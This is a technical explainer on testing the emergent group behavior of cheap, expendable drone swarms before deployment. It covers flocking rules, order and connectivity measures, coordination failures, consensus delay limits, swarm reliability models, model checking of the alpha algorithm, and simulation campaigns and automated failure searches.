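# Testing the Emergent Behavior of Cheap, Expendable Drone Swarms Before Deployment

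## Swarms, emergent behavior and the stages of testing

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate with one another in flight. Each drone adjusts its course based on what it senses of its neighbors or what they transmit by radio, and the group's movement results from these adjustments. The drones in a typical light show are a fleet rather than a swarm. Several hundred of them follow paths that a computer worked out beforehand, and if one drops out, the others fly on and leave a gap in the picture.

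*Simulation Experimentation of Swarms* (Jablonski, Mezzacappa and colleagues, 2024) lists reconnaissance, mapping, search and rescue and radiation detection among the uses of swarms that the US Department of Defense has explored. Some swarms consist of expendable drones ("attritable" in military usage), which are cheap enough that the user accepts losing some or all of them. Testers need to find out how such a swarm behaves as a group before it is fielded. Tests of a single drone can't reveal coordination failures, in which every drone works as designed but the group splits in two, swings back and forth or gathers in the wrong place.

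### Three rules for a flock

The standard example of swarming comes from computer graphics. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting each bird's path. The solution was to give every simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules, in order of priority:

1. Keep apart: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Match velocity: fly at about the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
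3. Stay together: steer toward the center of the nearby flockmates.

A boid reacts only to others within a set radius, and more strongly to the closest ones. Boids released near one another gather, line up and turn together, even though no rule describes a flock and no boid leads. Reynolds could not predict how a given run would go, and admitted that the surprises became less welcome as deadlines approached.

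Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2014), in *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots*, tested rules of this kind on ten real quadcopters. Each drone broadcast its position and computed its own steering, with no central computer. The team tuned the controllers to respond slowly so that individual drones would not wobble. A drone took about 1.5 seconds to follow a command. The controller caused only a small part of that lag, and the rest came from the reaction time of the commercial base aircraft, infrequent satellite position updates and the drone's inertia. Position reports from neighbors arrived about 0.4 seconds late and sometimes dropped out for seconds. In a group, these delays could produce chaotic oscillations, which the team compared to phantom traffic jams caused by drivers reacting late. The slow tuning therefore contributed to the flock's instability,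 even though it steadied each drone. The team corrected this by adding a kind of friction between neighbors to the flocking rules, which damps differences in their velocity.

### Emergence and the observer

Emergent behavior is a group pattern that arises from interactions and nobody wrote into any single drone's rules. The flock and the phantom traffic jam are both examples.

Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue that whether something counts as emergent depends on the observer. Their example is six dots moving evenly around a circle. If the dots are parts of one rotating object, there is no emergence. If they are separate objects that an outside force carries around, or that follow fixed paths, the emergence is nominal, meaning that many parts form a pattern without reacting to one another. If they are robots with a one-bit sensor, each turning one way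 when another robot is in view and the other way when none is, the emergence is weak, meaning that feedback among the parts produces the pattern. (Strong emergence, their last category, covers patterns that nobody can reduce to the parts.) The tracks are identical in all of these cases, so an observer has to know the inner workings to tell which one a recording of positions shows.

Some researchers disagree, holding that a pattern is emergent or not regardless of what anyone knows about it. Others hold that only the scale and boundaries of the observation matter. Vega and Nowzari also define "swarm" narrowly, excluding groups of dissimilar robots and groups whose members carry a program for the target shape. The broader sense (any group of drones that coordinate with one another) seems more useful for testing, since a mixed group can oscillate as readily as a uniform one.

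Testers don't need to settle the dispute, because the practical consequence is the same either way. Six drones on fixed paths will keep circling if their radios fail, while six that depend on one another's messages may scatter or collide. Testers can distinguish the two only by reading internal logs or by disturbing the group, either by removing a drone or delaying its messages. Vega and Nowzari themselves note that systems that look alike under controlled conditions can behave very differently when perturbed.

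The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) reproduces the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". To identify which behavior was unanticipated, a test team has to write down what it expects before the flight.

### Choosing what to measure

Vega and Nowzari offer a way to define group behaviors. An observer uses the tracks of all the drones to compute a few summary numbers, such as average speed or center of mass. A group behavior is present when those numbers fall inside a range the observer has set. Circling, for instance, means the average speed is above zero and every drone is equally far from the center.

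For a flock, the most common summary number is order, which measures how well the headings agree. Soria, Schiano and Floreano (2020), in *SwarmLab*, a drone swarm simulator, compute it as

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

where *N* is the number of drones and *v* is the velocity of each. Every term is the cosine of the angle between two drones' headings, so the order is 1 when all fly the same way and close to 0 when the headings are random.

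Order alone can be misleading. Suppose a flock of ten meets a tower, and five drones pass on each side and continue in parallel, out of radio range of the other five. The flock has split, but its order is still 1. The six circling dots score −0.2, even though they are perfectly organized. Researchers therefore usually combine several measures. *Networking the Boids is More Robust Against Adversarial Learning* (2018) pairs order with the number of separate groups. Soria and colleagues also count subgroups, along with collisions, and add a connectivity measure from graph theory that falls to zero when the network of drones sensing one another splits into disconnected groups. When they compared two sets of flocking rules in a simulated field of obstacles, drones following one set crossed faster and drones following the other flew more smoothly, without oscillations, so which set did better depended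 on the measure.

Averaging test results can also hide near misses. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) defines six measures and reports each over 100 trials per scenario. One is the distance between the closest pair of drones, averaged over the flight and over the trials. That average could be large even if drones nearly collided in a few trials. A separate success rate counts the trials with no collision, but near misses do not lower it. A tester concerned with rare events would want the smallest separation in every trial.

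No list of measures will be complete, as Jablonski and colleagues found at the US Army's Armaments Center. They simulated swarms of 10 to 50 drones searching a city for earthquake survivors, running each of 1,000 configurations ten times. Their main measure was the time needed to find 90% of the survivors. When they plotted every drone's position minute by minute, they noticed that the drones all flew back to recharge at the same time, which could leave the search area empty. The mission time would have reflected the delay but not shown its cause. They concede that someone reading the code could have found the problem, but the plot made its effect on the mission plain. It therefore seems sensible to set the measures in advance but also keep a complete record of each drone's movements.

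### How coordination fails

The flocking rules are enough to picture the main coordination failures:

- Splitting: the flock divides around an obstacle, and the halves drift too far apart to rejoin.
- Oscillation: drones brake and surge in turn because each reacts to where its neighbors were a moment ago.
- Deadlock: two drones meet at a narrow gap, each gives way to the other, and both hover until their batteries run low.
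- Collision: at 5 meters per second a position report 0.4 seconds old is 2 meters out, and a drone steers into the space that its neighbor has just entered.
- Convergence on a wrong point: every drone steers for the same spot, and the spot is too small or is not the target.
- Spread of one drone's error: a drone with a bad position fix swerves, its neighbors match its velocity, and the swerve passes through the group.

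Several of these problems are documented in the literature. An early version of Reynolds's program steered each boid toward the center of the whole flock, and widely scattered boids all converged there at once. Simply averaging the rules also caused trouble. When one rule produced a left turn and another a right turn, the two largely canceled and the boid could fly straight into the obstacle. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report on non-military drones, warns that coordination methods that work in simulation may oscillate or deadlock on real vehicles. Soria and colleagues cite the spread of errors from drone to drone as a reason to simulate first.

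Fixing one failure can cause another. Steering toward the center of the whole flock prevents splitting, but it also made the boids converge. Splitting is sometimes desirable. Reynolds wanted the flock to divide around obstacles, as real birds do, and a search swarm may cover more ground in two parts. The specification therefore has to state which splits are acceptable and for how long.

### The stages of testing

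Testing usually moves from cheap and artificial to expensive and real, with each stage replacing some part of the model by the thing itself.

The first stage is analysis, in which engineers work out, by hand or with proof software, what the swarm's rules imply under stated assumptions, such as how much delay a flock can tolerate before it oscillates. The result holds in every case that fits the assumptions but is not guaranteed in other cases.

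In simulation, the team runs a model of the swarm many times. SwarmLab can treat each drone as a moving point, which allows hundreds of them, or model a quadcopter's flight in detail, which takes more computation. Vásárhelyi and colleagues included delay, position error, slow satellite navigation updates and limited radio range in their simulation before they flew, because rules that assume instant reactions would have passed a simulation without these problems.

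A software-in-the-loop test runs the real flight software against simulated aircraft. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) ran ten copies of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, one for each simulated drone, and repeated each experiment ten times from identical starting conditions in clear, stable weather. This kind of test can expose software faults, but calm simulated air will not show how wind affects the group.

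Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real computers, radios or sensors to the simulated world. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025) describes a simple case in which the aircraft is simulated, but the onboard computer and ground station are the ones the team uses in the field. A serial cable links the onboard computer to the PC that runs the simulation. According to *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), this stage adds realistic communication delays and sensor noise, and lets engineers measure whether the system responds in time.

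The next stage is the live-virtual test, in which real drones in flight coordinate with simulated ones. Five real drones can fly with 45 simulated ones, for example, and a collision with a simulated drone damages nothing. The Department of Defense recommends a broader form, called live, virtual and constructive testing, for autonomous systems.

A small flight uses a few drones, often indoors with nets, tethers and motion-capture cameras. Outdoors, Vásárhelyi and colleagues first gave each drone its own altitude, so that an error in horizontal control would not cause a crash. They later flew all the drones at one height, where avoiding collisions depended on the rules. A full-size flight then uses the intended number of drones, and is the first stage to combine that number with real radio traffic and real air. Such flights are uncommon. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized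 Collision Verification* (2026) reports that few research papers on swarms include outdoor experiments of any size.

The testing described so far is mostly developmental, meaning it guides and checks the design. In the operational trial that follows, ordinary users operate the swarm under realistic conditions before it is fielded. The Department of Defense now wants these phases to overlap rather than follow a fixed order, and its guidebook describes a continuum in which testing continues after acceptance. But Jiang and colleagues report that many commercial drone developers go straight to real-world flights because they lack time, money or equipment, and so discover early bugs during those flights.

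### Verification and validation

Each of these stages involves both verification, which checks whether the developers built the swarm to its specification, and validation, which checks whether the swarm is fit for its use. A swarm can pass one and fail the other, as the Army's simulated search shows. The drones returned to recharge as programmed, so they would have passed a check against their program. But the swarm could still have failed validation, because a search team would have lost all its drones at once.

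Verification and validation also involve different people. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Pentagon's acquisition staff, says independent testers typically carry out validation, usually with the system's end users taking part. The weak point in verification is often the specification itself. The Department of Defense warns that requirements for autonomous behavior are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. *A Mission Engineering Framework for Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle Design in GNSS-Denied Environments* (2026) adds that the classical methods assume stable requirements and a fixed configuration, which does not hold for complex systems that change quickly.

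Simulators need testing too. Defense Department policy requires teams to verify and validate any model that supports a decision, and to accredit it for a specific intended use. A simulator that predicts flight paths well may still predict radio congestion poorly.

### What cheapness changes

Cheap hardware makes a swarm's behavior harder to predict. Boids are identical, but cheap motors, compasses and navigation receivers vary from unit to unit, so drones with the same software fly somewhat differently. Cheap drones may also lack the spare sensors and computers that expensive aircraft carry. The drones that Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew, built on an affordable commercial model, had a single satellite receiver and a radio with a typical range of 50 to 100 meters. The team traced second-long communication outages to the small onboard computer, whose ordinary operating system gave other tasks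 priority. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* also had to fit its safety checks within the timing, network, weight and power limits of off-the-shelf drones.

Software also changes faster than airframes do. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* describes the Pentagon's problem as fielding software-based capabilities faster than anyone can assess them. In a swarm, a small change to one rule runs on every drone and can alter how the whole group moves, so test results from the previous version may no longer hold. The directive on autonomous weapons requires further testing after such changes to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded.

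Because the drones are expendable, testers can fly them in conditions too risky for a costly aircraft and lose hundreds of them. These tests produce more evidence about individual drones than about the swarm, since a flight of a hundred drones is only one trial of the group. Accepting the loss of some drones also does not protect against a common-cause failure, in which one event or defect disables many at once. If each of a hundred drones has an independent 5% chance of failing, about five will fail and the rest may well finish the job. But if all hundred share a software fault that the same signal triggers, that signal could disable the whole swarm.

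## What mathematical proof can establish about a swarm

In the analysis stage, researchers use proofs and probability models to work out how much delay and how many failed members a group can tolerate, and whether its rules can ever leave a robot behind. Most of this work concerns idealized agents or small ground robots, so the results apply to drones only where the same assumptions hold.

### How much delay a group can tolerate

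Many swarm behaviors require the drones to agree on a number, such as a shared speed. In the simplest rule, each drone corrects a fixed fraction of the difference between its speed and each neighbor's every second. That fraction is called the gain. With a gain of 0.1 per second, a drone whose neighbor flies 1 meter per second faster speeds up by 0.1 meters per second each second. The corrections for several neighbors add up.

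If the links between drones work in both directions, connect the whole group and carry messages instantly, the drones' speeds always converge to the average of their starting speeds. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2006) explains that this holds even when links come and go, as long as the group stays connected at every moment.

Delay complicates this. In *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004), Olfati-Saber and Murray proved that the group still reaches agreement if, and only if, the delay τ is short enough:

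$$\tau < \frac{\pi}{2\lambda}$$

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that records which drones respond to which others and with what gain. Any disagreement in the group is a mixture of patterns, and without delay each pattern fades at its own rate. λ is the fastest of these rates. It is high when some drones have many neighbors all pulling them the same way, so it measures how strongly the group corrects its sharpest disagreements.

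A drone that corrects its speed sharply using old information can overshoot. If it was too slow, it keeps accelerating after it has caught up, because it is responding to an earlier speed difference, and then it has to brake. At the stability limit, each correction comes exactly a quarter of a cycle late and the swings stay the same size, while any longer delay makes them grow.

Suppose every drone hears every other, with a gain of 0.1 per second per neighbor. Then λ is the gain times the number of drones, or 0.5 for 5 drones and 5 for 50. The delay limit is therefore about 3.1 seconds for 5 drones and 0.31 seconds for 50. A half-second delay would not even cause an overshoot in a test with 5 drones, but the same software with the same delay would become unstable at 32. At 50, the swings would double in size about every second until the aircraft reached their physical limits.

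Larger swarms are less stable under this rule because of the way the pulls add up, not because of their size alone. Olfati-Saber and colleagues also describe a version in which each drone responds to the average of its neighbors. If each drone has a total gain of 0.4 per second, as in the group of five, and divides it among however many neighbors it hears, the delay limit for 50 drones is 3.8 seconds, slightly longer than for five. The table gives the limit for several arrangements. Its last column shows how long the slowest-fading disagreement among 50 drones takes to shrink by about two-thirds when there is no delay.

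| Arrangement | Delay limit, 5 drones | Delay limit, 50 drones | Time to agree, 50 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hear all, pulls add up | 3.1 s | 0.31 s | 0.2 s |
| One hub linked to all the others, pulls add up | 3.1 s | 0.31 s | 10 s |
| Ring, each hears two neighbors, pulls add up | 4.3 s | 3.9 s | over 10 min |
| All hear all, each averages its neighbors | 3.1 s | 3.8 s | 2.5 s |

The ring tolerates long delays at any size but takes so long to agree that it would be useless for most flights. The hub is the worst choice here, since it tolerates as little delay as the fully connected group and agrees much more slowly. Olfati-Saber and colleagues advise against networks in which a few members have very many links. Averaging gives up some speed but guarantees that, with a total gain of 0.4 per second, the delay limit never falls below about 2 seconds for any number of drones and any two-way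 network.

If drones update in steps and each adopts the average speed of its neighbors, two drones that communicate only with each other will swap speeds forever. Including a drone's own speed in the average prevents this. Extra information can also make a formation unstable. Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe a six-vehicle formation with a delay, in which the usual stability check on a single vehicle shows a comfortable margin. The formation becomes unstable when one vehicle also starts using its position relative to a vehicle it had previously ignored.

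A tester applying the limit needs to know where the delay arises. The formula assumes that a drone compares its neighbors' old speeds with its own equally old speed. It also applies to a drone that responds late to its own commands. But if only the messages are late, and the drone uses its own current speed and responds at once, this simple model settles at any fixed delay, though generally no longer on the average. Real aircraft have both kinds of delay, and in the flock that Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew, the slow response of the aircraft was the larger.

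### Why numbers do not guarantee safety

Bjerknes and Winfield point out in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* that one surviving robot is rarely enough for a swarm behavior that depends on interaction. This limits the usual argument that swarms are robust because many members can fail without stopping the rest. If each of *n* robots has failed with probability *q*, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *q*ⁿ, which quickly approaches 1 as *n* grows. This equals the chance that the swarm still works only if one survivor is enough.

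They showed this with ten e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. The robots had to travel together toward an infrared beacon, but each could sense only whether the beacon's light was reaching it, not its direction. Robots in the light kept slightly farther from their neighbors than robots in the shadow of others, and this difference was enough to move the whole group toward the beacon. In their experiments, this emergent movement required at least five robots.

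Bjerknes and Winfield therefore modeled the swarm as a system that needs *k* of its *n* robots. The probability that it still works is

$$R = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}, \qquad p = e^{-t/M}$$

where *p* is the chance that a single robot is still working at time *t* and *M* is the average time to failure. Each term of the sum is the probability that exactly *i* robots have survived. They set *M* at eight hours, a figure from an earlier two-year study of 13 robots from three manufacturers. After eight hours, the one-survivor formula gives a swarm of ten a 99% chance of still working. If the swarm needs five, the chance is 29%.

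This version still treats every failed robot as absent, but in the experiments the kind of failure mattered. A completely dead robot was an obstacle that the others steered around. A robot whose motors had failed but whose sensors and signals still worked was much worse, because its neighbors kept treating it as part of the group and stayed close to it, which hindered the group's movement.

Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear of the failed robots, averaging ten runs for each case. A robot that caused no hindrance would have been left behind in 328 seconds. One dead robot raised this to 387 seconds, and two raised it to 453. With one motor failure, the average was 879 seconds. With two motor failures, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs, and as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

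Larger swarms do worse on this task. They move more slowly and have farther to go to get clear of a failed robot, so their escape time grows in proportion to their size, at about 88 seconds per robot. They also have more robots that can fail. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a swarm could recover as long as at least 90% of its robots worked. A swarm of 40 would need nearly an hour to escape one partly failed robot. Between four and five robots would be expected to fail in that hour, and the swarm can lose only four and still recover, so its reliability is 0.5. If the average time to failure rises from 8 hours to 24, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 grows from about 20 robots to about 70.

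The exact numbers shouldn't be applied to drones. The 90% threshold is extrapolated from ten robots, and the model assumes the swarm stays round as it grows. A quadcopter that loses its motors falls out of the group instead of anchoring it. A closer equivalent might be a drone that hovers in place, or keeps broadcasting an old position, while its neighbors still count it as a member. The formula also assumes robots fail independently, so it doesn't cover failures that share a common cause.

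The experiment refutes, with a counterexample, the general claim that a swarm is robust because it is large. It also suggests that a team should test with partly working drones as well as switched-off ones, because switching drones off produces only the mild kind of failure. Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need some way to detect and isolate faulty members, which they compared to an immune response. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes dealing with gradual faults before they hinder the group. In almost all of the cases tested, this performed at least as well as waiting for faults to appear.

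### Checking every possible run

Model checking examines the swarm's rules themselves, whereas a reliability model gives only the odds of success. An engineer describes a simplified version of the system as a set of states and the possible steps between them. Software then searches every path for one that breaks a stated requirement. If it finds one, it prints the path so the engineer can see how the failure happens.

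In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues applied this to the alpha algorithm, a set of rules for keeping robots together using only short-range radio. A robot drives forward by default. If the number of neighbors in range falls below a threshold, called alpha, that counts as leaving the group, and the robot turns around. When it regains contact, it makes a random turn, which keeps the group from clumping together.

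To make the search finite, the researchers placed two or three robots on a small square grid whose edges wrap around. Each robot faced one of four directions and moved one square at a time. The requirement was that a robot that loses contact always regains it eventually.

For two robots, the result depended on how the model treated time. The requirement failed when the robots could move at independent rates, because one could take hundreds of steps before the other reacted. It also failed when they took turns. When both moved at the same moment, it held in every case the researchers tried. They eventually decided that simultaneous movement was closer to reality than independent rates, because the real robots travel at nearly the same speed and check their contacts several times during each movement. They had first expected the opposite, since real robots share no clock. Their decision seems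 reasonable, but the positive result therefore depends on a judgment about timing that the software could not check.

With three robots, the requirement failed even when all of them moved at the same time. In one failing path, two robots head north, one behind the other, while the third heads south. The third loses contact after one step, turns around and follows, but all three move at the same speed, so it never gets back in range. The other two still have each other as neighbors, so they never turn back. Doubling the radio range or requiring two neighbors instead of one did not remove the problem, and the researchers reproduced the same kind of failure in a separate simulation. This weakness arises when a single link connects part of the group to the rest. The algorithm's designer already knew of it and had developed an improved version called the beta algorithm.

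With an alpha of one, a swarm of four could split into two pairs and still meet the requirement, since each robot would have a neighbor. Dixon and colleagues mention this but set it aside because they checked at most three robots. For a larger swarm, the software could have certified the kind of split that a tester wants to catch.

The researchers stopped at three robots because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of robots, a problem called state explosion. On a five-by-five grid, one robot has 25 possible positions, 4 directions and 2 modes of movement, which makes 200 states. Two robots have 200², or 40,000, combinations, three have 8 million, and ten would have about 10²³. Three-robot cases took up to several hours on the researchers' desktop computer. Faster machines and more efficient encodings make it possible to check more robots, but even in this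 simple world each additional robot still multiplies the number of combinations by 200.

### Results for any number of robots

Parameterized verification tries to determine whether a property holds for every swarm size at once, instead of adding robots one at a time. The general problem is undecidable, so no procedure can do this for all systems, but some methods work for particular kinds of systems.

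*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) models one robot in detail and merges all the others into a single abstract robot. The abstract robot records which states have at least one robot in them, but not how many. The resulting model is finite and includes everything a swarm of any size could do, so if a requirement holds in the model, it holds for every swarm.

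A failure in the merged model is inconclusive, because the merging can allow combinations that no real swarm would reach. In that case the software searches for a cutoff, a swarm size beyond which adding robots no longer changes the answer. If it finds one, checking every size up to the cutoff gives the answer for swarms of any size. Some systems have no cutoff, so the search may never end.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio wanted to know whether the alpha algorithm's failure with three robots would disappear in a larger swarm, as one might hope for an emergent behavior. Their software took about nine minutes to establish that the algorithm has a cutoff of three, whereas a direct check of seven robots ran out of time. The requirement failed at the cutoff, so it fails for every swarm of more than two robots.

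No number of simulations could have established this result, but it applies to a narrow setting. The robots moved on a five-by-five grid and could share a square, because the method could not handle collision avoidance. The proof also shows only that a robot can get permanently lost, not how often this happens. The frequency may matter more for an expendable swarm, because the user has already accepted some losses. Lomuscio and Pirovano extended the approach to questions about probability in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*. That problem is also undecidable in general, so their procedure gives an answer only in some cases.

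In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), Kouvaros and Lomuscio formally defined what an emergent property of a swarm is. For swarms that fit their model, they gave a procedure that always determines correctly whether the swarm has such a property, and they applied it to the beta algorithm. These results show that emergence can be predicted for simple rules in a simple world. Vega and Nowzari describe a view in the literature that emergence is inherently unpredictable and can only be discovered by running the system. That view may still hold for most swarms that anyone would want to fly.

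### What the models leave out

All of these results describe a model, and each model omits things that affect real drones.

Radio is usually the crudest part of these models. The delay limit assumes the same fixed delay for every link, and the guarantee that allows links to come and go assumes no delay. In the checks of the alpha algorithm, robots always hear each other within range and never one square beyond it. Real links fade, drop messages and deliver others late. Dixon and colleagues suggest adding probabilities for unreliable sensing near the edge of the range, which would make the model more realistic but harder to check.

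The grid simulation leaves out wind. A simulated robot always reaches the square it was heading for, while a gust can push several neighboring drones sideways at once. The simulation also leaves out errors in how a robot senses its own position, although some methods, such as the one in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, allow for them.

A neural network trained to steer a drone has no short list of rules that a researcher can translate into states and steps, as the alpha algorithm does. Methods exist for bounding a neural network's outputs, but a proof about a swarm would also have to bound what happens when many copies of the network react to one another.

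The proofs about agreement also assume that every drone follows the rule. Olfati-Saber and colleagues note that if one member never changes its value, all the others eventually adopt it, and that if two such members hold different values, the group never agrees. The first case is useful when the member is a chosen leader, but the others will also adopt the value of a drone with a stuck sensor or one under an adversary's control. The swarm still agrees, so a test that measures only agreement would count the run as a success.

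Researchers can check whether an omission from a model matters by studying the same swarm at several levels of detail. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, combine formal models of the whole group with simple simulations, detailed simulations and real robots. If the results differ, at least one level is missing something, and the researchers know where to look. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the levels may share the same mistake. For example, a simulator and a formal model might both leave out wind.

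### Cheaper proofs about code

Another obstacle, until recently, was that formal proofs about real software took years of expert work. That is changing quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

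The proofs show that certain programs will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover only 239 entry points into the libraries and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and they assume a model of the processor and the operating system.

Proofs of this kind could rule out one common-cause failure in a swarm by showing that no message below a certain size can crash the code every drone uses to decode its neighbors' messages.

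But crash-free code would not have helped the robots running the alpha algorithm, which got lost while following their program correctly. To prove something about the group, engineers also need a model of the air, the radio links and the other drones. A model of a processor can follow its published specification, but there is no specification for the wind and radio traffic of a future mission. AI may well make it easier to derive the consequences of such a model, but checking the model still requires measurements. For the delay limit, a team would have to measure the delay with the full swarm flying, because radio traffic grows with the number of drones and a figure measured with five may be too low for 50.

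## Simulation campaigns and automated searches for failure

Simulation is less complete than a proof but can be more detailed. A model checker follows every path through a small grid world, while a simulator follows one path per run through a world that can include buildings, imperfect sensors and dozens of drones. Testers either spread their runs evenly over many conditions to learn how the swarm usually performs, or use a program to steer the runs toward conditions in which the swarm fails.

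### How an agent-based simulation works

Most swarm simulations are agent-based, meaning that the program gives each drone its own position, sensors and rules and contains no description of the group. Time advances in small steps. In each step, the program does the following:

1. It works out what each drone senses and which messages reach it. Random numbers settle uncertain events, such as whether a camera picks out a person.
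2. It applies each drone's rules to that information and chooses a movement.
3. It moves all the drones, along with any people or vehicles in the scene.
4. It records the new positions and ends the run if the mission is complete or time has run out.

Runs with identical settings end differently because of the random numbers, so testers repeat each setting many times.

In DroneLab, the simulator used for the Army's earthquake search, each drone has a ranked list of behaviors such as avoiding collisions, recharging and keeping formation. Jablonski and colleagues created three roles by changing the ranking. "Social" searchers stay close together, "anti-social" searchers spread out, and relays keep a set distance from their nearest neighbor so messages can get through. The map reconstructs Kobe, Japan, after the 1995 earthquake. Each run places about 300 of the 919 simulated survivors in new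 random locations.

Such models usually simplify flight, radio and sensing. A simulated drone may turn instantly and be unaffected by the air its neighbors push down. Two drones may receive each other's messages perfectly up to a fixed range, however many others are transmitting. A camera may be modeled as a single probability of noticing an object. *Employment of Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Drone Swarms* (Gulosh, 2018), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, assumes that drones can sense in every direction, take off instantly and cannot be destroyed. Gulosh notes that the instant launches make the thesis's estimates of swarm size optimistic.

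In return, simulation is fast and inexpensive. One simulated mission took about ten minutes on Gulosh's laptop, crashes damage no drones, and many computers can run missions at once. Flying 50 real drones requires airspace, a crew and 50 charged batteries every time. Simulation is therefore the only stage of testing in which running the whole swarm thousands of times is routine.

### Covering many conditions with few runs

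Gulosh calculates that testing every combination of eight factors, at five levels each, would take 390,625 runs. At ten minutes per run, that is 7.43 years on a laptop, even with only one run per combination.

A designed experiment varies all the factors together, in a small set of combinations that covers the whole range. Changing one factor at a time would miss interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Gulosh used a Latin hypercube. In its basic form, this design divides each factor's range into as many levels as there are combinations to test, and uses each level once. With five combinations, for example, swarms of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 drones would each appear once, and so would each of five radio ranges.

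How the levels are paired also matters, because if larger swarms always had longer radio ranges, nobody could tell which had helped. Gulosh therefore chose a "nearly orthogonal" design, which keeps the factors almost uncorrelated. The swarm experiments used 129 combinations to cover seven factors, and the correlation between any two factors stayed within 0.04 of zero.

### Two military simulation studies

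Gulosh simulated a Marine infantry company clearing a village and the surrounding farmland, based on a mission from the author's deployment to Afghanistan. Reconnaissance drones searched for enemy fighters ahead of the company. In one experiment, the company used the single drone it already had, with 65 combinations of settings. In another it used a swarm that flew as one flock, and in a third it used a swarm divided into two groups with separate sectors. Each swarm experiment tested 129 combinations of seven factors, including the number of drones, their spacing, sensor quality and the delay in passing on what they saw. Each combination was run 100 times, for a total of 32,300 missions, which the thesis rounds to 30,000.

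The main measures were the time until the company identified its first enemy fighter and the number of casualties it took. With the single drone, the first identification took 15.5 minutes on average. Identification times varied widely by chance, and 100 runs with identical settings had an average of 11.5 minutes, a standard deviation of 3.6 minutes, and one run of about 23 minutes. On average, the swarms let the company engage two to three times as many enemy fighters as the single drone did, and the two-group swarm cut casualties by up to half. Gulosh recommends 15 drones for the single flock and 12 for the two groups. Because a battery lasts 45 minutes, a mission of two and a half hours would need 60 drones for the single flock or 48 for the two groups.

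These numbers measure mission effectiveness, not the rate of coordination failures, which the study could not easily have measured. The model never removed a drone, so a collision could not shrink the swarm. Gulosh also analyzed the average of the 100 runs at each combination, which would hide an occasional split. The thesis includes a notice that its computer programs "cannot be considered validated".

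Jablonski and colleagues used a similar design for the Army's 1,000 configurations but added a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the simulator's results. They fitted a small neural network to 750 of the configurations, used 150 to tune it and kept 100 to check it. The network could then estimate the mission time for configurations that nobody had simulated.

The simulations showed that the best mix of roles depended strongly on communication range. When ten drones could communicate over only 50 meters, a team made up entirely of social searchers finished fastest. At 350 meters, the best team mixed social and anti-social searchers, and the mission was about 20 minutes shorter. A tester who chose the roles at the shorter range and then upgraded the radios would have kept the wrong team. Increasing the range beyond 350 meters brought little further gain, while adding drones kept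 shortening the mission up to the maximum of 50 drones.

The surrogate generally predicted the held-out configurations well, but for one it badly underestimated how long the end of the mission would take. Such fitted models tend to smooth over unusual runs. This does little harm when choosing a good configuration, but a team looking for coordination failures needs to examine those runs.

### Steering toward failure

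A campaign that spreads its runs evenly will probably miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in one of every 100,000 runs, the Army's 10,000 runs would have had about a one-in-ten chance of including it.

An automated search needs a score for how close each run came to failure, and a method for changing the conditions to make the score worse. For collisions, the score could be the smallest distance between any two drones. Runs with smallest distances of 3 meters and half a meter both count as passes, but the program can use the difference to identify which change in conditions brought the swarm closer to a crash. A genetic algorithm is one method for changing the conditions. It keeps the worst runs, combines their conditions, makes small random changes and runs the simulation again. *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (Wei, Timmis and Alexander, 2017)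 applied this idea to swarms.

The score has to match the mission. *RSFuzz* (2024) lists three objectives that each drone has to meet: reaching its destination, avoiding obstacles and keeping a safe distance from the others. A group that hovered forever at a safe spacing would do well on the last two but never reach its destination. It is harder to score a group that splits up, because the program has to distinguish an acceptable split from a failure.

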